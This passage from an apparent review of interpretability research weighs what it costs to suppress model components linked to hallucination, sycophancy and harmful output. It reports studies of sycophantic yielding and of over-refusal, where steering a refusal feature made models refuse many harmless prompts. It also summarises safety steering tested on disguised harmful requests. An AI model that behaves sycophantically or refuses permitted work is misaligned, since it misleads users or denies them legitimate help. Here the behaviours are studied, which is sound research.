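These figures are R, the share of right answers, which suppression lowered in both models. Since refusals count as incorrect here, the combined share of wrong answers (W) and abstentions (A) must have risen by as much as R fell. In Gemma, wrong answers therefore became rarer only if abstentions rose by more than 2.4 points. This may have happened, but the scoring doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so the experiment establishes only a loss of right answers.

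Accuracy fell in both models, whether the neurons were switched off or doubled. If the neurons only produced errors, switching them off should have left accuracy unchanged or raised it, and doubling them should have had the opposite effect. The result is more consistent with disturbing neurons that help the model answer questions in general.

The effects are small, though. A drop of 2.4 points is 12 questions in 500, and suppressing random neurons from the same layers accounted for 7 of those 12. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the drop from suppressing the selected ones. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have an effect beyond that of random neurons. But their significance tests compare the suppressed model with the unmodified one, so they don't test that conclusion directly.

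The replication also differs from the original in ways that could make suppression look more damaging. Cavus and colleagues fixed the penalty in advance, so their procedure did not favour neurons the model could spare. They also kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues scaled only those with a positive weight. A neuron with a negative weight is more active in right answers, so switching it off could well lead to fewer of them. Finally, they suppressed 9 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, while the original selection contained about 35.

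Cavus and colleagues did not run MMLU or a similar test either, and they call doing so the most important next step. Such a test might show a drop, since steering Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points.

### Neurons that change with the sample

The cost of suppressing "the hallucination neurons" is hard to pin down when the selection itself is unstable. Cavus and colleagues drew five random resamples of their training data, repeated the selection on each, and compared the resulting sets A and B by their Jaccard similarity:

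J(A, B) = (neurons in both sets) / (neurons in either set)

The average similarity was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Two sets of ten neurons with a similarity of 0.47 share about six neurons.

Changing the penalty to one that spreads weight over correlated neurons made a bigger difference. Only 1 of the 10 trivia neurons, 2 of the 8 biomedical neurons and none of the 4 search neurons stayed among the top-ranked neurons. No neuron appeared in the selections for all three datasets.

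Most of the selected neurons have near-duplicates that stay switched on, so suppressing a whole cluster of similar neurons might remove more errors but also lose more right answers. The small losses in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of what stronger suppression would do.

Which components are selected also depends on the subject. Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers in six domains and tested each one in the other five. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The average fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. In Nemotron 4B, a classifier trained on code vulnerabilities scored 0.210 on moral questions, so activity that indicated an error in code tended to indicate a correct moral judgement.

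Vaddi and Vaddi warn that suppressing neurons from one domain might increase hallucination in another. When they tried it, the hallucination rate in other domains changed by 0.0001. They counted every answer that didn't match the key as a hallucination, so the rate also measures capability. On balance, suppression removed hardly any errors and lost hardly any right answers. Steering vectors can also fail to transfer between question formats. Raj's hallucination vectors worked on two-choice questions but slightly increased hallucination in free text.

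### Features for known and unknown entities

Ideally, a model would decline only the questions it would otherwise get wrong. To do that, it needs an internal signal of what it has learned. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

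They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that separate the two groups. The score of a feature for known entities is

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

To find a known-entity feature that would work for all four entity types, they computed s for each type and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They found an unknown-entity feature the same way. For example, the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-entity feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

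When researchers added the unknown-entity direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it processed 100 questions about unknown entities, the model declined to answer nearly all of them. When they removed this direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, refusals fell sharply. The direction therefore helps prevent hallucination, and suppressing it makes the model answer more questions that it should decline.

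Adding the known-entity direction also had a similar, slight harmful effect, and in one example the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The known-entity feature is therefore linked to failure, even though it is normally active when the model is about to answer correctly. Turning it down to reduce hallucination would put those correct answers at risk.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a way that steering could make a model lose correct answers. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in the later layers collect facts about an entity and carry them to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer. These heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to entities the model knew, so the intervention seems to make facts harder to retrieve as well as making the model less willing to state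 them. The steered model declined a question about a famous basketball player that it could otherwise answer.

The steering was also very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the experiment with 400 questions about unknown entities, at the lowest strength in the original range. Abstentions rose from 33% to 79%. The increase ranged from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for films.

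These abstentions include replies that reject the entity or the question's premise, and such replies rose from 43 to 105. But "unknown" here means unknown to the model, and the original entities came from a database of real ones. If the model says that a real song doesn't exist, its reply counts as an abstention, even though the user has received a different false statement.

We can't tell how many correct answers the same steering would prevent by counting abstentions on unknown entities. *Dr. No* (2026) measures both abstentions and lost correct answers in models that answer questions about images, using sparse-autoencoder features linked to abstention.

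| Intervention | Accuracy on answerable questions | Accuracy on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| The same prompt plus feature steering | 50.7% | 93.2% |

Adding steering to the prompt gained 10.8 points on unanswerable questions and lost 16.8 on answerable ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, adding steering is worthwhile only when more than 16.8/(16.8 + 10.8), or 61%, of the questions are unanswerable. The threshold would be lower where a false answer does more harm than an unnecessary refusal, and higher where the task rewards guessing.

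The steering also worked less well on questions that prove unanswerable only after several steps of reasoning. *Dr. No* suggests that the features reflect what is visible in the prompt and miss gaps that appear later.

### Facts the model has but can't retrieve

If a model never learned a fact, the best suppression can do is make it abstain, apart from a lucky guess, but suppression could correct a wrong answer if the model knows the fact and fails to retrieve it. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) deliberately caused such failures by fine-tuning three models on question-and-answer pairs, varying the share of answers that the model didn't already know. Training only on unfamiliar facts roughly halved accuracy on other questions, compared with training on familiar ones.

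They looked for sparse-autoencoder features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unfamiliar facts increased. They then steered the model with these features one at a time and kept the ones that raised accuracy most.

| Model | Trained on familiar facts | Trained on unfamiliar facts | Unfamiliar facts, best single feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
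| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

The models had not been trained to abstain and answered with short facts, so nearly every right answer gained replaced a wrong one. Suppressing a single feature closed between 21% and 39% of the gap. Across the features that Dimakopoulos and colleagues examined, the model trained on familiar facts also got 72–87% of the recovered facts right. Suppressing features that had not changed during fine-tuning mostly lowered accuracy.

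This is the clearest case of suppression improving factual accuracy, but the experimenters had themselves damaged the models, and they picked both the feature and the steering strength to maximise accuracy on questions of this type. The average relative improvement was 21.2% on new questions, close to the 23.0% on the questions used for selection. However, the new questions came from the same dataset, and many of the gains were on geographical facts such as a country's capital, so the results don't show how suppression affected the models' other abilities.

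In Llama and Mistral, the best feature to suppress was one whose activity had already fallen during fine-tuning, so suppressing it moved each model further from its state before fine-tuning rather than simply reversing the damage.

### Speech recognition

Costs are easier to measure in speech recognition, because the correct output is nearly always clear. For a recording of traffic it is nothing, and for a recording of speech it is the words. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, often invents fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. Researchers can count these inventions on recordings of noise, and measure the cost of preventing them on recordings of speech. The usual measure of cost is the word error rate:

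WER = (substituted words + missing words + inserted words) / (words actually spoken)

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict from sparse-autoencoder features which noise recordings the small version of Whisper would mistake for speech. They then shifted each of the 100 features with the largest weights in the direction that made a mistake less likely. At a moderate strength, the average rate of false detections fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while the word error rate on clear English speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Inserting the autoencoder without any steering had already raised the word error rate to 5.2%, because it reproduces Whisper's activations imperfectly.

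At three times that strength, false detections fell to between 0% and 3%, depending on the dataset, but the word error rate reached 98.4%. A program that never wrote anything would have no false detections and a word error rate of 100%, so this setting made Whisper almost useless.

The follow-up study, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), compared several methods on Whisper large-v3, a larger version of the model. The hallucination rates below are for recordings of city sounds and include every recording that Whisper's filters failed to reject. The table also includes Calm-Whisper, an earlier method that finds attention heads responsible for hallucinations and either switches them off or uses fine-tuning.

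| Method | Hallucination rate | WER, clear speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 90.2% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Feature steering, last encoder layer | 30.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Feature steering, two encoder layers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Heads switched off (Calm-Whisper) | 24.1% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Heads fine-tuned (Calm-Whisper) | 15.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

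Steering with a difference of averages, which is essentially CAA, roughly doubled the errors on clear speech and barely reduced hallucination. Feature steering in the last layer removed about two thirds of the hallucinations and added less than one error per hundred words. Steering a second layer as well removed about a third of the remaining hallucinations but raised the errors on speech by more than half. Fine-tuning reduced hallucination the most and added almost no errors on speech, so much of the loss from switching heads off was avoidable.

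The losses were much larger in Chinese than in English. Steering features in the last layer raised the character error rate on two Chinese test sets from 9.3% to 42.9% and from 10.5% to 39.3%. Aparin and colleagues attribute this partly to the autoencoder, which was not trained on Chinese speech. Inserting the autoencoder without steering raised the error rates to 19.1% and 21.1%, averaged over layers, so steering seems to account for more of the increase than the autoencoder does.

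The study's lowest hallucination rate came from steering the first layer of the small model at a strength tuned for the last layer. This reduced the rate on recordings without speech from 72.6% to 0.9%, but the word error rate on clear English speech was 124%. Substituted and missing words can't outnumber the words spoken, so at least 24 of the 124 errors per 100 words were insertions. On one of the Chinese sets, the error rate was 751%, so Whisper inserted at least 650 characters for every 100 spoken. The study's hallucination rate excludes these insertions because it counts invented text only when nobody is speaking.

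## What does suppressing sycophancy-linked components cost?

Users are often right, so a model made less sycophantic may also reject true statements or ignore good evidence. This is called over-correction.

Researchers have steered models away from sycophancy since the 2023 work on Llama 2 that introduced CAA, but they usually measure only how often the model still defers to the user. Luo and colleagues also tested cases where the user was right, as did *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026). *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where the user provided evidence. Chen and colleagues gave the most detailed account of the mechanism in their work on attention heads, but they tested only cases where the user was wrong.

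### Rejecting true statements

Buchan gave Llama 3 8B contradictory statements on 25 topics, one at a time, and asked whether it agreed. Some topics were matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs are better, and others were factual, such as whether the Earth is flat or round. Buchan prompted the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. On seven topics, nearly all of them matters of taste, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took.

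The steering vector was the average activation when the model disagreed minus the average when it agreed. Adding it lowered agreement on the seven sycophantic topics from 93% to 9%. Agreement with true statements also fell, by 14% in one of Buchan's calculations and 20% in another. The model still produced coherent text, so it had not broken down.

The loss was larger under a neutral prompt that didn't mention a friend. With that prompt, the model agreed with only 5% of the statements on the sycophantic topics before steering, so there was almost no sycophancy to correct. Steering at half the original strength still lowered its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the casual prompt. A developer who applied this vector to every conversation would therefore do the most damage in conversations where the model wasn't being sycophantic.

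These figures come from six factual topics and one model, so their exact size is uncertain. Buchan also tried Mistral 7B, but steering barely reduced its sycophancy, so that experiment wasn't a useful test of the side effects.

The vector contrasts agreement with disagreement, so we would expect it to affect every kind of agreement. Buchan found that activations from sycophantic and factual agreement lie in largely different subspaces, but that the vector projects almost equally onto both. The model therefore has information that could separate the two, but this vector doesn't capture it. Buchan suggests that the distinction may be clearer in individual attention heads, whose outputs are mixed in the residual stream.

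### Ignoring evidence

Ma and colleagues ask a question, then reply to the model's answer either with pressure ("I think the answer is ... Are you sure?", naming a wrong answer) or with a note containing real evidence. They measure two rates:

yielding = (right answers abandoned under pressure) / (right first answers)

updating = (wrong answers corrected after evidence) / (wrong first answers)

A good intervention lowers yielding without lowering updating. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 70.5% on yielding and 60.7% on updating across four datasets.

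The steering experiments used TruthfulQA and four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues counted a setting as selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved both when the evidence came as a reference note and when the user presented it as a personal view. Only 5 of 36 settings qualified, or 10 of 36 after they projected each steering vector's direction out of the other. A setting that halved yielding but left updating unchanged would fail this test, so failing it doesn't mean that a setting did harm. In the best setting for Gemma 3 4B, yielding fell by 10.3 points while updating rose by 6.2 and 9.9 points, so the trade-off is avoidable at least sometimes. Some of that improvement may be luck, because the setting was the best of many.

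Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to entanglement between the two behaviours. On TruthfulQA, the behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of their top 50 attention heads, depending on the model. Their steering vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.6.

This probably overstates how much the behaviours share. Ma and colleagues compared both kinds of reply with a conversation that had no reply at all, so a component that responds to any follow-up message, or that writes out the answer regardless of why it was chosen, would count toward both behaviours. Finding components specific to sycophancy requires a comparison in which the answer changes for a reason other than sycophancy.

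### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues built such a comparison from three versions of each multiple-choice question. Suppose the right answer is (D), helium.

- The plain prompt contains only the question and its choices, and the model answers D.
- The deceptive prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is hydrogen, and the model answers B.
- The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion, but the labels of helium and hydrogen trade places. The model again answers B, which is now correct.

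The study started with 2,476 MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering. For each model, it kept the questions that the model answered correctly, still answered correctly when the choices were swapped, and got wrong once the user stated a wrong opinion. Among the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly both times, a wrong opinion from the user changed its answer on 32.8%.

They then copied activations from the plain run into each of the other runs and measured how far this restored the original answer. Let Δ be the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the changed one. The recovery is

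(Δ after patching − Δ before patching) / (Δ in the plain run − Δ before patching)

so 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery.

In Llama, patching the residual stream of the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, then abruptly restored the answer. The model therefore retrieves its answer from layer 17 onward. In the deceptive run, recovery began around layer 12, so information about the user's opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer.

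Patching one head at a time separated the two steps. Chen and colleagues call the later group answer-retrieval heads because their effects in the deceptive and label-swapped runs were closely correlated (0.85). The earlier group, the opinion heads, mattered only when the user had stated an opinion.

The table shows the effects of patching several opinion heads together and of setting single opinion heads to zero. Because of how the questions were selected, sycophancy and accuracy on plain prompts both start at 100%, and accuracy on deceptive prompts starts at 0%.

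| Model | Sycophancy after patching | Largest gain on deceptive prompts, one head zeroed | Largest loss on plain prompts, one head zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

The opinion signal is concentrated in a few heads in Llama and more spread out in Mistral and Gemma. Removing it from those two models therefore requires ablating more heads, and each additional ablation could damage something else.

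Patching and ablation do not remove the same thing. The plain and deceptive runs differ only in the opinion, so patching replaces the part of a head's output that depends on the opinion and keeps the rest. Ablation deletes everything the head does. A head can carry a strong opinion signal and also do other work that the model needs, in which case it would rank high by patching and still be a poor choice to remove. Chen and colleagues therefore zeroed each candidate alone, added the resulting accuracies on plain and deceptive prompts, and ranked the heads by this sum. (Pinpoint tuning, which retrains a few heads instead of deleting them, is another way to try to keep their other functions.)

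They then zeroed the heads cumulatively in that order. They present the results as curves and report that zeroing a small set of heads removes most of the sycophancy with minimal loss of plain accuracy. This is the best evidence so far that an intervention can reduce sycophancy without much other damage, but the ranking favours heads that the model can do without on these questions. The test also used only questions that the model had answered correctly under several rearrangements, and accuracy may fall more on questions it answers less reliably. However, zeroing tends to do more damage than a better replacement value would, so some of the 5 or 6 points lost with the worst single heads may be avoidable.

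None of this shows how the model would treat a user who is right. If opinion heads carry the user's opinion whether or not it is true, removing them should make the model answer as though the user had said nothing. That is a milder fault than the one Buchan found, where steering pushed the model toward disagreement, but it would still make answers worse when the user is right and the model would otherwise be wrong. Chen and colleagues could test this by adding a prompt in which the user names the correct answer to a question the model gets wrong.

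The opinion heads also seem to have a use besides sycophancy. Seven of the ten strongest in Llama's chat model were already among the ten strongest in the base model, which had not been trained to hold a conversation. The chat model's ten strongest had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the answer-retrieval heads hardly changed. Later training seems to have amplified an existing mechanism for using claims in the text. Turning the heads down to their base-model strength might preserve some of that function, though Chen and colleagues didn't try it.

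### Why "Are you sure?" is different

Chen and colleagues found mostly the same opinion heads when they used free-form trivia questions, moved the opinion to a second turn, or described the wrong answer without naming it. In each case, 8 of the 10 strongest heads in Llama matched the original ten. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", 4 of the 10 matched.

When a user expresses doubt without proposing an answer, there is no user opinion for a head to encode. Several of the heads involved instead encode the model's original correct answer after the user objects. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer, letting another replace it. Ablating the opinion heads would therefore leave much of this behaviour intact. Ablating the doubt-related heads might stop it, but could also make the model stick to answers it should reconsider.

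In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) used steering to try to stop models from abandoning right answers when a user doubts them. They trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell conversations where the model abandoned a right answer from those where it kept one. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed each head's output along its probe's direction, away from sycophancy. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to TruthfulQA questions before and after the user objected.

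The last column below follows from the other three. It is the share of wrong first answers that became right after the user objected.

| Model | First answer right | Right after doubt | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.4% | 42.6% | 40.7% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B, heads steered | 54.8% | 53.6% | 34.4% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.8% | 37.2% | 51.7% | 25% |
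| Llama 3.2 3B, heads steered | 51.2% | 49.3% | 25.0% | 22% |

Steering hardly changed the accuracy of first answers, and it didn't make either model much less likely to correct wrong ones. Gemma corrected more of them. If steering had worked by making the models repeat their first answers, the last column would have fallen sharply.

The percentages are consistent with a small test set of 164 questions. In Llama, abandoned answers fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, far more than chance would explain. In Gemma, they fell from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. Random directions in the same type of component also lowered the rate in Llama, to 42.7%, so part of the improvement there may come simply from disturbing the model.

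Performance fell more when Genadi and colleagues steered the feed-forward blocks. In Llama, steering these blocks in four layers lowered first-answer accuracy from 51.8% to 41.5%, and steering several layers sometimes produced repetitive nonsense. They also tested head steering on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but, like Gao and colleagues, they report only how often the models abandoned right answers there, not how accurate the first answers were.

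The method may not work in every model. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failed search for a direction that controls whether a model gives in to pushback.

### Role vectors against CAA

A developer can steer the model toward a character who is less likely to flatter, instead of looking for a component linked to sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors from the library released with *The Assistant Axis*. Each vector is the model's average activation when it plays a role minus its average when it acts as its usual self. They compared the vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with a CAA vector computed from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3 32B on philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion.

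Their main measure is

log p(answer the user favours) − log p(other answer)

On this measure, the critical roles achieved an average of 68% of CAA's reduction in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. But in Gemma they lowered the share of sycophantic answers about as much as CAA did, by an average of 9.2 points compared with 8.9. In Qwen they achieved only about 62% of CAA's effect on that share, lowering it by 13.0 points compared with 20.9.

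Random vectors also had a large effect in Qwen. At the strength used for CAA, they lowered the main measure by 1.10 on average, compared with 1.97 for CAA. Some of the apparent success of both methods in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model. A role's effect also can't be reliably predicted from its name. Steering toward Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen Kelkar and colleagues reduced it by steering away from those roles.

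The revised version of *Playing Devil's Advocate* withdraws a claim from an earlier abstract that role vectors, unlike CAA, kept the model accurate when the user was right. This would have been a strong reason to prefer role vectors. The claim was based on a test that gave Qwen eight true and eight false statements and used a program to score its answers by searching for keywords. The program gave the Skeptic vector 13 out of 16 and CAA 9, but it made mistakes, such as marking CAA's answer as hedging when the model plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. When an AI reviewer reread the saved answers and checked whether the correct fact was there, Skeptic, Judge, CAA and the unsteered model all scored 16, while Devil's Advocate scored 13, with three answers unresolved.

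Eight true claims are too few to rule out over-correction. If steering made the model reject 14% of true claims, it would still accept all eight about 30% of the time. The reviewer also knew which vector had produced each answer, and most of the saved answers were cut off at 500 characters. Kelkar and colleagues did not test general capability, so it is unknown whether role vectors impair the model's knowledge or reasoning.

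Their main test also forces a choice between two answers, so it can miss a change in how the model flatters. Raj's steering lowered sycophancy scores in free text. But in *Beacon* (2025), steering mostly removed emotional validation, and hedged agreement with the user's framing made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Only 11 errors were left to classify, so this is only a hint that some sycophancy remains in a politer form.

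### Backup heads

An intervention that barely reduces capability is less impressive if it also leaves most of the sycophancy in place. This can happen when other components have the same function as the ones removed, as the near-duplicates of hallucination neurons may. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for such backups among the attention heads of Gemma 2 9B. They used prompts to induce three kinds of sycophancy, driven by warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance, in 948 situations involving social pressure.

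They zeroed heads alone and in pairs, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence. For heads A and B, they calculated

ratio = KL(both zeroed) / (KL(A zeroed) + KL(B zeroed))

Two heads in layer 22 had a ratio of 0.235 in the warmth condition. Jain and colleagues interpret low ratios as a sign of backup heads that can substitute for each other.

That interpretation is doubtful. If B takes over when A is missing, removing either head alone should do little and removing both should do a lot, which gives a high ratio. A ratio below 0.5 means removing both heads did less than removing one of them. That looks more like two heads pushing the output in opposite directions, so the effects of removing them partly cancel.

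Other pairs had ratios of 1.4 to 1.7, which would fit backup better but don't prove it either. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so two equal heads that push the same way would have a ratio of (1 + 1)²/(1² + 1²) = 2 even if neither backed up the other.

Jain and colleagues have better evidence for redundancy at the level of directions. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift toward approval-seeking and 86% of the shift toward warmth. But removing up to 32 such directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of deleting the layer's whole output. The directions can therefore produce the behaviour but are largely unnecessary for it. One likely reason is that the experimenters removed them at one layer and only at the last token, so later layers could still get the same information from earlier tokens.

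The result was similar in a much larger model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies 57 attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B involved in both sycophancy and lying. Replacing their outputs with averages changed the sycophancy rate by +3.5 points (confidence interval −10 to +17), which was indistinguishable from the effect of random heads. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways, but the interval is too wide to rule out a useful reduction. Zeroing shared heads lowered agreement with opinions by 6.5 points in Llama 3.3 70B but slightly raised it in Gemma 2 2B.

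Neither study measured accuracy with the heads removed, so the cost of suppressing enough heads to overcome any redundancy is unknown.

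## What does suppressing harm-linked components cost?

Making a model less harmful can make it less useful in two ways. It may refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. It may also get worse at tasks that have nothing to do with harm, such as solving maths problems. These problems need separate tests because either can occur without the other.

### Strengthening a refusal feature

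In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured both costs early on. They tried to reduce harmful output by strengthening refusal rather than by suppressing a component that causes harm. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and recorded which of the autoencoder's 24,576 features were active while the model refused one plainly dangerous request. They tested these features and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals. They then steered the model by clamping this feature, which means holding its activation at a fixed high value whatever the prompt.

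WildGuard, in the table below, is a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many written to mislead the model.

| Measure | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
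| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate by 5 percentage points for unsafe prompts and 28 points for safe ones. Even the weaker setting would be hard to justify in a general chatbot. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. At the WildGuard rates, a clamp of 10 would make the model refuse 32 more of the harmful requests and about 3,400 more of the 9,900 harmless ones. The increase in harmless requests refused would probably be smaller in practice, because most harmless requests look less suspicious than WildGuard's safe prompts.

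O'Brien and colleagues found that steering lowered accuracy in every MMLU category, including harmless subjects such as maths. Over-refusal doesn't explain the drop, because they found no refusals in the benchmark answers. The steered model picked answer C far more often than any other letter, which may account for some of the MMLU loss, but not for the 47-point fall on GSM8K, which has no answer letters. Errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction can't be the cause either, because the team added back whatever part of the activation it failed to reproduce.

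The damage also doesn't seem specific to refusal. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, benchmark scores sometimes fell further than they had with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Holding one feature at a high value on every prompt may be enough to disrupt a small model, whatever the feature represents. Clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B similarly lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%.

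### Suppressing the features behind a harmful answer

Strengthening refusal leaves the features that support a harmful answer active. The method in *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suppresses those features and strengthens refusal at the same time. It first lets the model begin its answer without steering, keeps up to 32 tokens of that beginning, and scores each sparse-autoencoder feature by how much it supports them:

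support = activation × (rate at which log p(opening words) rises with the activation)

The method then weights the scores to favour later layers and penalise features linked to refusal or formatting. In Qwen3.5 4B, it sets the 12 highest-scoring features to zero and regenerates the answer from the start. It also strengthens two refusal features during the first eight tokens.

Ding and colleagues tested this on 300 prompts that hide a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking task. Each has a harmless counterpart with the same setting, which makes the test of over-refusal strict. They used a base model without chat training, so it complied with nearly everything at first. The table also includes a gated version, which steers only if the features active on the prompt match a pattern typical of harmful prompts closely enough. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA contains graduate-level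 science questions, and MT-Bench grades open-ended conversation out of 10.

| Measure | No steering | Random features zeroed | REINS | REINS, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 90.3% | 90.4% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Clear refusals of harmful prompts | 3.7% | 3.3% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| Refusals of matched harmless prompts | 3.7% | not reported | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
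| GPQA accuracy | 40.0% | 40.0% | 35.1% | 40.0% |
| Exam answers changed | 0% | 1.0% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| MT-Bench | 7.25 | not reported | 3.15 | 7.22 |
| IFEval | 41.7% | not reported | 21.4% | 41.4% |

Without the gate, REINS lowered scores on the two exams by less than 5 points, but it cut the MT-Bench score by more than half and the IFEval score by nearly half. These free-text results don't support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that REINS largely preserves general capability. One of the comparison methods, which suppresses features more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, similarly lowered MMLU-Pro by only 2 points but MT-Bench from 7.25 to 3.06.

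The exam scores also understate how much REINS changed the model's answers. It altered about a quarter of them, but many changes replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected a mistake. In the 2-billion-parameter version of the model, 41.3% of the answers changed while accuracy stayed almost the same. That version scored 26.7% on GPQA before steering, which is close to guessing among four options, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose there.

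Free text may have suffered more because of how the features were selected. For the exams, Ding and colleagues reused the features they had selected for harmful prompts. If REINS instead selects new features for an ordinary request, the features that most support the model's answer may be the ones it needs to answer well. The exams were small, with 70 questions from MMLU-Pro and 30 from GPQA, so the exact size of the loss on them is uncertain.

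The random control is weak because the features it zeroed were usually already zero. Each autoencoder has 20,480 features, of which about 128 are active on a typical token. Among 14 randomly chosen features, the expected number active on a given token is only 14 × 128/20,480, or about 0.09. The control shows that zeroing a few arbitrary features doesn't make the model safer, but it can't show whether an equally large disturbance in another direction would have lowered the scores as much. Raj's KL-matched vectors would be a better comparison.

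The gate removed nearly all the measured losses because it opened on 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and only 3.5% of the others. But its calibration and test used the same kinds of prompts, so it might open more often on unfamiliar harmless requests. When it did, users would get the same losses as with the ungated method.

### Toxicity and fluency

Studies of toxic language, such as insults and slurs, usually measure cost as a loss of fluency. In *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), the experimenters measured how well each neuron's activation separates toxic sentences from harmless ones. They then multiplied the neuron's output by

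α = 2(1 − AUROC)

whenever the AUROC was above 0.5. A neuron at chance level keeps its full output, one with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect detector keeps none. In the table, toxicity is a score from 0 to 1, perplexity is on Wikipedia text, and the last column is average accuracy on common-sense questions.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Common-sense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.38 → 0.18 | 9.00 → 9.52 | 50.4% → 48.0% |
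| Falcon 40B | 0.40 → 0.24 | 7.39 → 7.63 | 57.1% → 56.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 → 0.17 | 6.24 → 6.96 | 57.2% → 57.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.38 → 0.22 | 5.98 → 7.96 | 53.1% → 52.9% |

A larger rise in perplexity did not mean a larger drop in accuracy. Suppressing the harm-linked components raised perplexity by a third in Llama 2, where accuracy hardly changed, but by only 6% in Falcon 7B, where accuracy fell most.

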